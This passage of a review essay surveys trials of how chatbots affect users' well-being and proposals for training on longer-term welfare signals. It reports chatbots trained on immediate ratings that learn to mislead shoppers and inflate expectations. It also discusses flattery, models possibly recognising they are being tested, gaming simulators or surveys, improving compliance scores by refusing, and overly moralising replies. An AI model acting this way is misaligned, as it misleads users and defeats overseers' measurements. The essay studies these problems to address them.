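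Talking about feelings left people with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) at the end of the month than debating policy did. The people who talked about their feelings were no worse off than those who had only one session, so the conversations may have been a missed chance to help rather than a harm. This second comparison is weaker because it is again between people in different trials.

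### Flattery and satisfaction with other people

A later trial isolated the effect of flattery by keeping the chatbot's tone the same across versions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks.

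People who used the flattering version were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (0.20 SD). The groups didn't differ in mood or in time spent with others, so a survey of mood alone would have missed the effect. The researchers suggest that the chatbot changed what people compared their friends with. People in the neutral group felt clearly better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, while those in the flattering group felt almost equally understood by both.

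Satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The researchers also chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, and flattery is likely to matter more in these cases than in ordinary use. The people without a chatbot answered surveys only at the start and end, so we can't tell from the weekly results whether flattery lowered satisfaction or the neutral version raised it.

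In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, and 55% wanted to continue with the flattering one. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. If companies let users pick a personality, many will probably pick the flattering one.

### Advice that people followed

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults each have one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. The control group talked about their hobbies, and the rest discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Even among people with the most serious problems, 62% said they had.

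Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, well-being was about the same in both groups and roughly back to where it started. Advice can therefore change what people do without making them measurably better off.

People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group, so the difference doesn't show that the advice worked. People who act on suggestions may be more willing to change their lives, or more eager to give the researchers good news. The trial randomized only the topics, and participants decided for themselves whether to follow the advice.

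Luettgau and colleagues found that only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages contained potentially harmful advice. A filter caught those messages before anyone saw them, but without it, 22 participants would have received at least one.

### Whether knowing the user helps

Giving chatbots memory or personal information about their users has so far made little difference to the users' welfare. Luettgau and colleagues found slightly higher well-being at follow-up when GPT-4o had access to people's personal details, though no higher than in the hobby group. In the Kirk trials, memory had no effect on emotional or social health.

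In *Tailored to you* (September 2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a trial of two ways of personalising a chatbot. They analysed data from 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had no information about them, another had a memory of previous days, and a third had a summary of a questionnaire they had filled in. People felt closer to the chatbot each day, and the closeness grew about as fast with all three versions.

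Over five days, the number of personal details people shared grew faster with the version that had memory than with the version that didn't. But when asked, people did not report having disclosed any more. Surveys alone would have missed this change, so trials should measure what people do as well as what they say. Five days is too short to show whether sharing more was good for them.

### Heavy use, confiding and cause

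People who use chatbots heavily tend to be lonelier, but it isn't clear which comes first. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by OpenAI and MIT, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least a few minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent more time on it ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers accounted for their scores at the start.

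But participants chose how long to chat. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might well have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, and her starting score would not reflect this. The researchers randomly assigned only the type of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and the type of conversation. The trial can therefore show the effects of those features, but not of heavy use.

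Even the results for voice need careful interpretation. People who used the voice versions were slightly less lonely than people who used text, but only in an analysis that adjusted for time spent. Voice made people talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice compared with 4.4 with text. People who spend equal time on voice and text may therefore differ in other ways, so the adjustment can undo the benefit of random assignment. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot and, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge, the season could have caused the fall.

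The best-known evidence on confiding in AI companions comes from a one-time survey, so it is even weaker evidence of cause. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, an app with thousands of chatbot characters, for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. People who used the app mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users, particularly if they used it intensively or confided in it. Stanford University (2026) calls the link with confiding striking because confiding in other people tends to go with higher well-being. One possible reason for the difference is that a chatbot cannot confide in return.

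Zhang and colleagues point out that unhappy people may also be more likely to seek out a companion and confide in it. The result for confiding depends on how companion users are defined. 12% of participants chose companionship as their main purpose, but 51% used words like "friend" or "partner" to describe their chatbot. With this broader definition, confiding no longer made a statistically significant difference. Across all users, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being in the survey data, but this correlation is equally weak evidence that chatbots do people good.

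To show that confiding causes harm, researchers would have to change how much people confide. They could randomly assign some users a companion that asks personal questions and others one that steers towards lighter subjects. They would then compare the two full groups, including users who were asked personal questions but didn't confide.

### Trials in which chatbots helped

In experiments reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues (2024) found that people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. The relief was about as large as after talking to another person, and larger than after watching YouTube videos. In a week-long experiment, the companion kept reducing loneliness from day to day.

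A trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC) had a less favourable result. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' messages, but students were more likely to return empathy to a person. The researchers suggest that caring for someone else may help relieve loneliness.

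These results are compatible because De Freitas and colleagues mainly measured how people felt around each conversation, whereas the UBC researchers compared loneliness before and after two weeks. Sam also left students in a less negative mood than journaling did. For a hedonist, a more pleasant 15 minutes each day is a benefit even if nothing else changes. One of the UBC researchers also points out that students have plenty of people to talk to, so a companion might do more for an isolated older person. Denton and colleagues cite research suggesting that chatbots can also help people practise difficult conversations and go into the real ones with more confidence.

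The largest benefits come from a chatbot built for treatment. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot, which was developed at Dartmouth College. The 210 participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks while the others stayed on a waiting list. Among people with depression, scores on a symptom questionnaire had fallen after four weeks by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list, and after eight weeks by 7.9 and 4.2 points. Symptoms of anxiety and concerns about eating also improved more with Therabot.

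These effects are much larger than any change in well-being in the trials of general chatbots. Therabot's users had more room to improve, and its designers targeted the same symptoms the trial measured. But people on a waiting list know they aren't getting the treatment, which may affect how they feel and what they report. The trial is good evidence that Therabot works better than waiting. It doesn't show whether Therabot works better than an ordinary chatbot or a human therapist, or how it affects parts of life that a symptom questionnaire leaves out.

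### Comparing the trials

| Trial | Length | Comparison | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Friendly and cold versions | Emotional health | 0.00 SD |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Flattering and neutral versions | Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.20 SD lower with flattery |
| Luettgau and colleagues | One chat, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | Personal advice and chat about hobbies | Well-being | No clear difference at follow-up |
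| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Voice and text | Loneliness | Slightly lower with voice, after adjusting for time spent |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | Personalised and ordinary versions | Closeness to the chatbot | No clear difference |
| UBC | 2 weeks | Chatbot and journal | Loneliness | No clear difference |
| Heinz and colleagues | 4 weeks, follow-up at 8 | Therabot and waiting list | Depression symptoms | 3.5 points lower with Therabot at 4 weeks |

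Which comparison is fair depends on the decision the study is meant to inform. A developer choosing how friendly to make a chatbot should compare friendlier and colder versions, as Kirk and colleagues did. Someone deciding whether to recommend chatbots to lonely students needs to know what else the students could do with the time, so the UBC comparison is more useful. Neither comparison shows what would happen if a person had no chatbot. That is hard to test because people assigned no chatbot can still open ChatGPT. A third of the participants in the main Kirk trial had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year. Researchers can at least ask about outside use, and they can answer more than one of these questions by including several comparison groups in a trial.

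Dropout can distort any of these comparisons. Suppose one version makes a tenth of its users worse off by 1 SD, and all of them leave the trial. If the other users are unaffected, an analysis of those who finish will find no harm, although the true average effect is −0.1 SD. Similar dropout rates across versions make this less likely but don't rule it out, because another version might lose as many people to boredom. Akbulut and colleagues analysed only people who completed all five days, about 90% of those who started. In the Kirk trial, 91% of those who had at least one conversation reached the final session, and in the Luettgau trial about 95% returned.

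These trials had good retention partly because they paid people to have short conversations, often on set topics. Payment keeps people who would otherwise have quit, and short sessions exclude people who talk to a chatbot late into the night. The results are therefore most informative about moderate use by ordinary adults, and provide little evidence about the people at greatest risk.

Four weeks was long enough to see the novelty wear off, but too short to see the lasting effects. If the trends in the Kirk trial had continued, the friendly versions' remaining lead would have disappeared after about eleven more sessions. The questionnaires on mood and depression cover only the previous two weeks, so the final survey reflected only the second half of the trial. Friendships and careers change even more slowly. And because the main Kirk trial took its last measurements as people lost access,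 nobody knows whether their sadness lasted an evening or a month. One more survey a few weeks later would have shown this at little cost. A yearly survey of even a few hundred participants could begin to show whether people who find conversations with friends less satisfying eventually have fewer friends.

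## Training on signals closer to long-term welfare

Trials that follow people for weeks are too slow and expensive to score every answer in a training run. Developers can instead look for a signal closer to long-term welfare than a thumbs-up that still arrives soon enough to train on. The options range from scoring features of a single answer to checking how people fare after whole conversations. Cheaper signals require developers to assume more about how the signal relates to people's lives.

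### Features of a single answer

Of the options that Anderson and colleagues describe, the one that needs the fewest resources is to reward features of an answer that psychologists link to well-being. Their examples are helping the user live with ambiguity instead of resolving it too soon, inviting her to consider someone else's perspective, and keeping emotional support separate from agreement. When the user describes the quarrel with her sister, saying "that sounds painful" offers support, whereas saying "you did nothing wrong" also takes her side. A language model could check for these features in seconds, and the developer could add the result to the reward.

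The evidence for this is indirect. People who readily consider other perspectives may tend to have better well-being, but that doesn't show that a chatbot helps people by prompting them to do so. Anderson and colleagues accept that researchers would first have to validate the features against outcomes that matter. Even a validated feature could fail under training, because a chatbot can learn the wording without learning when to use it. It might ask "how does your sister see this?" in every answer, including to someone whose sister has been threatening her.

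### Ratings from people who know what happened

A shopper who needs an 8K television will be pleased if a chatbot tells her that a set has 8K resolution. If she rates the chatbot before the television arrives, her rating reflects what she expects, so a false claim can get as high a rating as a true one. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that training on such ratings teaches chatbots to inflate people's expectations. They propose showing raters the outcome before they give a rating. Because real outcomes can be slow or harmful, they use a language model to simulate what the shopper decides and what happens next. The simulator doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims for information about the television, so the chatbot can't raise its score by misleading the simulator.

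They tested this on small open models that advised simulated customers about shopping, restaurants and courses. The model knew the features of three options, and the customer had to ask about them. A customer who bought something without the feature she needed scored −1, and one who bought nothing scored 0. One who bought a suitable item scored the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price she paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable item cost $400 scored 0.8. In the shopping task, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed the average score below zero, so customers would have done better on average by buying nothing. Training on ratings given after the simulated outcome raised both satisfaction and the score.

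The researchers then had 200 people use one of two trained models in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the item.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
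| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have seen almost no difference between the models. The hindsight model was also slightly less sycophantic than the original model on a separate benchmark, although its training covered only shopping.

But a television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, and the researchers told participants what they needed. To judge advice about a quarrel, the simulator would have to predict how the sister would react to an apology and how the relationship would change over the next few months. Liang and colleagues accept that complex situations with many stages will need more elaborate simulations. Training could also teach the chatbot to exploit the simulator's mistakes, even if the chatbot never misleads it.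 If simulated sisters always forgive someone who writes a long letter, the chatbot will learn to recommend long letters.

Asking real users later avoids the simulator's mistakes, but it helps only with harms that users notice. A buyer finds out that a television was a bad purchase, but Claude's users still tended to approve of conversations that had left them with false beliefs.

### Predicting how a conversation will turn out

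A developer could also collect conversations with users' later outcomes, and train a model to predict the outcome from an unfinished conversation. Anderson and colleagues suggest using these predictions to reward individual replies, so that the chatbot doesn't have to learn from one delayed score.

In an invented example, the model predicts a welfare score of 0.50 before a conversation with three replies. The prediction falls to 0.45 after the first reply and rises to 0.65 after the second. The user's actual score three months later is 0.60. Each reply earns the change that follows it:

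first reply: 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05

second reply: 0.65 − 0.45 = +0.20

third reply: 0.60 − 0.65 = −0.05.

The rewards add up to 0.10, the difference between the actual outcome and the first prediction. The predictions in between cancel out, so they affect how much reward each reply gets but not the total. This is a simple case of *potential-based shaping*, a method for making delayed rewards easier to learn from without changing which behaviour gets the most reward.

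That guarantee depends on measuring the real outcome at the end. A developer who doesn't want to wait three months might use the model's final prediction instead, and the chatbot would then learn to produce conversations for which the model predicts a good outcome. The model may also predict better outcomes after warm endings only because past users with easier problems tended to have them. Anderson and colleagues propose the method without testing it, and note that it doesn't determine which outcome to aim for.

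### Comparing whole conversations

The most expensive option is to compare complete conversations by how users fared afterward, and train the chatbot to produce more conversations like those that led to less regret or greater clarity. The developer doesn't have to decide which reply made the difference, but it does have to follow up with users. The users being compared also have different problems and circumstances, so a difference in how they fared may not be due to the chatbot.

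These differences make each comparison very noisy. Suppose a candid version of a chatbot leaves users better off than a flattering one by 0.05 standard deviations on average, and welfare follows a bell curve. If you pick one user of each version at random, the candid version's user will be better off about 51.4% of the time. The developer would need about 9,900 such pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and would then know only which version is better. Anderson and colleagues have not tested this method either. With effects this small, real outcomes seem more useful for choosing between a few versions than for training on individual conversations.

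### Written principles

A developer can describe how a chatbot should behave and train it on that description, instead of relying on what users approve of. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of the reasons behind them. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to generate training data, including example conversations, suitable responses and rankings of possible responses. The company still uses human ratings as well, hiring people to choose between answers.

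In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to. Claude should not flatter people or encourage them to rely on it when that isn't in their interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

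Anthropic also treats moralising and paternalism as failures. It worries that requiring Claude to always recommend professional help when people discuss their emotions might teach Claude to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. Anthropic therefore prefers judgement to rules in most cases, and asks Claude to weigh a user's long-term flourishing alongside their immediate wishes and their right to make their own decisions.

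Principles can penalise flattery that users enjoy, which is hard to do with ratings. However, whoever applies the test of reflection still has to guess what the user would endorse. Denton and colleagues add that constitutional methods generally assess outputs in isolation, so they can miss effects that build up over many conversations. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, object that Claude's constitution leaves its ethical terms undefined, and recommend anchoring them in human rights law. That would give outsiders a firmer standard for judging Anthropic, though human rights law gives little guidance on how often a chatbot should agree with a user.

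### Whether models follow the principles

Recent models follow such documents better than older ones did. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, into 197, then tested models against them in long, adversarial conversations. Violations of Anthropic's document fell from 15.0% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% with Sonnet 4.6, and violations of OpenAI's fell from 11.7% with GPT-4o to 3.6% with a version of GPT-5.2. The auditors could not tell how much of the improvement came from training on the documents, from better training in general, or from models recognising that they were being tested.

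Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested models against both documents with a different method. GPT-4o failed 70.7% of the strict requirements that applied to it in OpenAI's Model Spec, while two Claude models failed 0.0% and 9.1% of those in Anthropic's constitution. After allowing for differences in how demanding the documents are, the researchers could not detect any tendency for models to follow their own maker's document better than other models did. The two audits also reported very different figures for GPT-4o, so the result depends heavily on the choice of rules, prompts and scoring. When Rhodes and Singer changed the model that judged the answers, one model's overall score varied by up to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the ranking of the models stayed the same.

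Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which covers the model's pre-release tests, reports better adherence to the constitution and much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6. It also reports slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Training a model to flatter less may therefore make its responses worse in other ways, which a developer that measured only sycophancy would miss. These tests all measure the model's behaviour, not whether people end up better off using a model that follows the constitution more closely.

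### Combining several measures

Because every signal has gaps, developers will usually need several. They can combine the signals in a weighted sum, set limits that a model must meet, or keep some out of training and use them only for monitoring. Anderson and colleagues recommend treating helpfulness, support, truthfulness and users' control over their own lives as separate goals, and setting limits on unjustified agreement and manipulation.

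Suppose a company is choosing between two models and scores them on several measures, each from 0 to 100. Candour is the percentage of test conversations in which the model avoids unwarranted agreement.

| Model | Task success | Users feel supported | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| B | 74 | 78 | 85 |

The winner depends on the rule.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
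| Equal weights | 80 | 79 | A |
| Half the weight on candour, a quarter on each of the others | 77.5 | 80.5 | B |
| Candour must be at least 80 | Fails | Passes | B |
| Task success must be at least 75 | Passes | Fails | A |
| Both limits | Fails | Fails | Neither |

A limit stops task success from making up for flattery, but gives the company no reason to improve candour beyond 80. During training, a developer can enforce a limit with a penalty that grows as long as the model breaks the limit. If both limits matter, the company should keep its current model until it has a better candidate, though waiting is harder to accept when a launch date is near.

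Companies can check how much the weights matter by trying many of them. If the other two measures share the remaining weight equally, model B wins once candour has more than 37.5% of the total, so small disagreements about the weights could change the decision. In other cases the weights make no difference. Rhodes and Singer tried 10,000 sets of weights on the three quantities they measured, and the ranking of the models never changed. They still prefer to report separate scores, because a single number doesn't show how a model got it. For example, a model can improve its compliance score by refusing to answer, since their main score excludes refusals.

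A measure kept out of training can reveal problems that the training formula leaves out. If the company had trained only on task success and support, model A would look clearly better, averaging 85 compared with 76. A separate check of candour would show that model A agrees when it shouldn't in 30% of the test conversations.

### What well-being benchmarks measure

Several public benchmarks are now meant to test whether models support human flourishing. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) scores answers with a list of weighted questions. A response gets 3 points for referring to any principle of the relevant part of flourishing, but only 0.5 for giving references for its facts and 0.25 for being concise. Another question is whether the answer would "plausibly increase sustained subjective well-being". The judge predicts this from the text, because the benchmark doesn't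 track how anyone fares after receiving the answer. If a user asked for help with her sister, a model could score well by talking about close relationships in general terms without helping her.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) takes a more promising approach by using research from several disciplines to set standards for how models should behave. It aims to let developers anticipate effects on people. How well it can do this depends on the quality of the research behind each standard and on whether findings about one model and one group of users apply to others.

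Developers' own tests cover acute dangers better than gradual ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports mental health evaluations on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, but has no separate section on emotional reliance. Before releasing the earlier Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found through such tests that the model had become worse at responding to some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and largely fixed this by changing the instructions that Claude receives on its website. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. Such tests can show whether a model encourages dependence in a given conversation, but finding out whether users become dependent requires measuring the same people repeatedly, as in the four-week trials.

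### An opt-in mode and a longer horizon

Anderson and colleagues want every provider to offer at least one widely available mode that it trains and evaluates for long-term well-being. Users would choose a role for the chatbot. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks a problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. In coach mode, the chatbot might point out to a user that she has asked four nights in a row whether a quarrel was her fault, and suggest that she talk to her sister. It would briefly explain why, citing goals she had stated, and she could overrule it or switch modes.

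The mode would also track patterns across a conversation or several weeks, such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, or lost sleep. Providers would publish what each mode optimises for and repeat the same tests after major updates. It would be quicker for a company to add roles and reminders without changing how it trains the model. Anderson and colleagues argue that these features would conflict with a model that has learned to seek approval, and that the company might gradually weaken them to improve its other metrics.

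Denton and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, want long-term effects to shape training more generally. They call the present focus on immediate satisfaction *alignment myopia*, and group the possible long-term harms into four areas: thinking, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI first made the doctors more productive but gradually eroded their expertise. A satisfaction rating or mood survey probably wouldn't detect that erosion. Denton and colleagues also include effects on society, such as people's ideas becoming more alike, which an experiment on individual users could miss.

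Their proposal is less specific than Anderson and colleagues' mode. They call for ways to turn evidence from diaries and long-running surveys into training objectives, data and tests, but do not provide a training method. They want developers to find out when short-term and long-term benefits conflict, without discarding immediate preferences or replacing them with one fixed idea of welfare. For a company starting now, an opt-in mode is easier to build and test, and its results could show which of the longer-term harms deserve attention first.

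### Objections to training for well-being

Critics worry that a company that trains for well-being will impose its own idea of a good life. Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose the mode, see the reasons for any challenge and overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people, and want outsiders to be able to audit them. Laukkonen and colleagues also rely on consent. The slight rise in moralising responses from Sonnet 5 suggests that the risk remains even when a company tells its model not to lecture people. Measuring progress towards users' own goals would reduce the risk, though some users will set goals that harm others.

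Long-term measurement also threatens privacy, because a developer has to contact people again and connect their answers to what they told the chatbot. Anderson and colleagues propose collecting as little data as possible, and only from people who opt in. They also point out that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, with no outside check on the long-term effects. A developer can compare two versions of a chatbot knowing only which version each person used and how they fared, but training on outcomes also requires the conversations, including what users wrote about people who never agreed to take part. This is a good reason to use outcomes for evaluation before using them for training.

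Another reason to start with evaluation is that single answers are too noisy to reveal a difference between versions, while an average over several thousand users can reveal one. The results may apply only to the kind of people who opt in, but randomly assigning those people to versions would still give a fair comparison.

Training for well-being might also make chatbots less useful or less pleasant. In the shopping experiment, however, people were nearly as satisfied with the more honest model before they learned the outcome, and much more satisfied afterwards. People could also keep using an ordinary chatbot for coding, because the new mode would be optional. A more serious problem is that many people may not choose the new mode, since most participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment preferred the flattering chatbot. An opt-in mode could serve mostly people who already welcome criticism.

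Finally, any new measure can become a target. If a company trained a chatbot on two-week welfare surveys, the chatbot might learn to cheer people up just before the survey arrives. Keeping some measures out of training helps, but repeated testing can make those measures less reliable too. Suppose a harmful version has a 5% chance of passing a monitoring test by luck. If the company tests 14 such versions, there is about a 51% chance that at least one will pass. The company should therefore limit how many versions it tests, record the failures, and confirm any pass with a new group of users.
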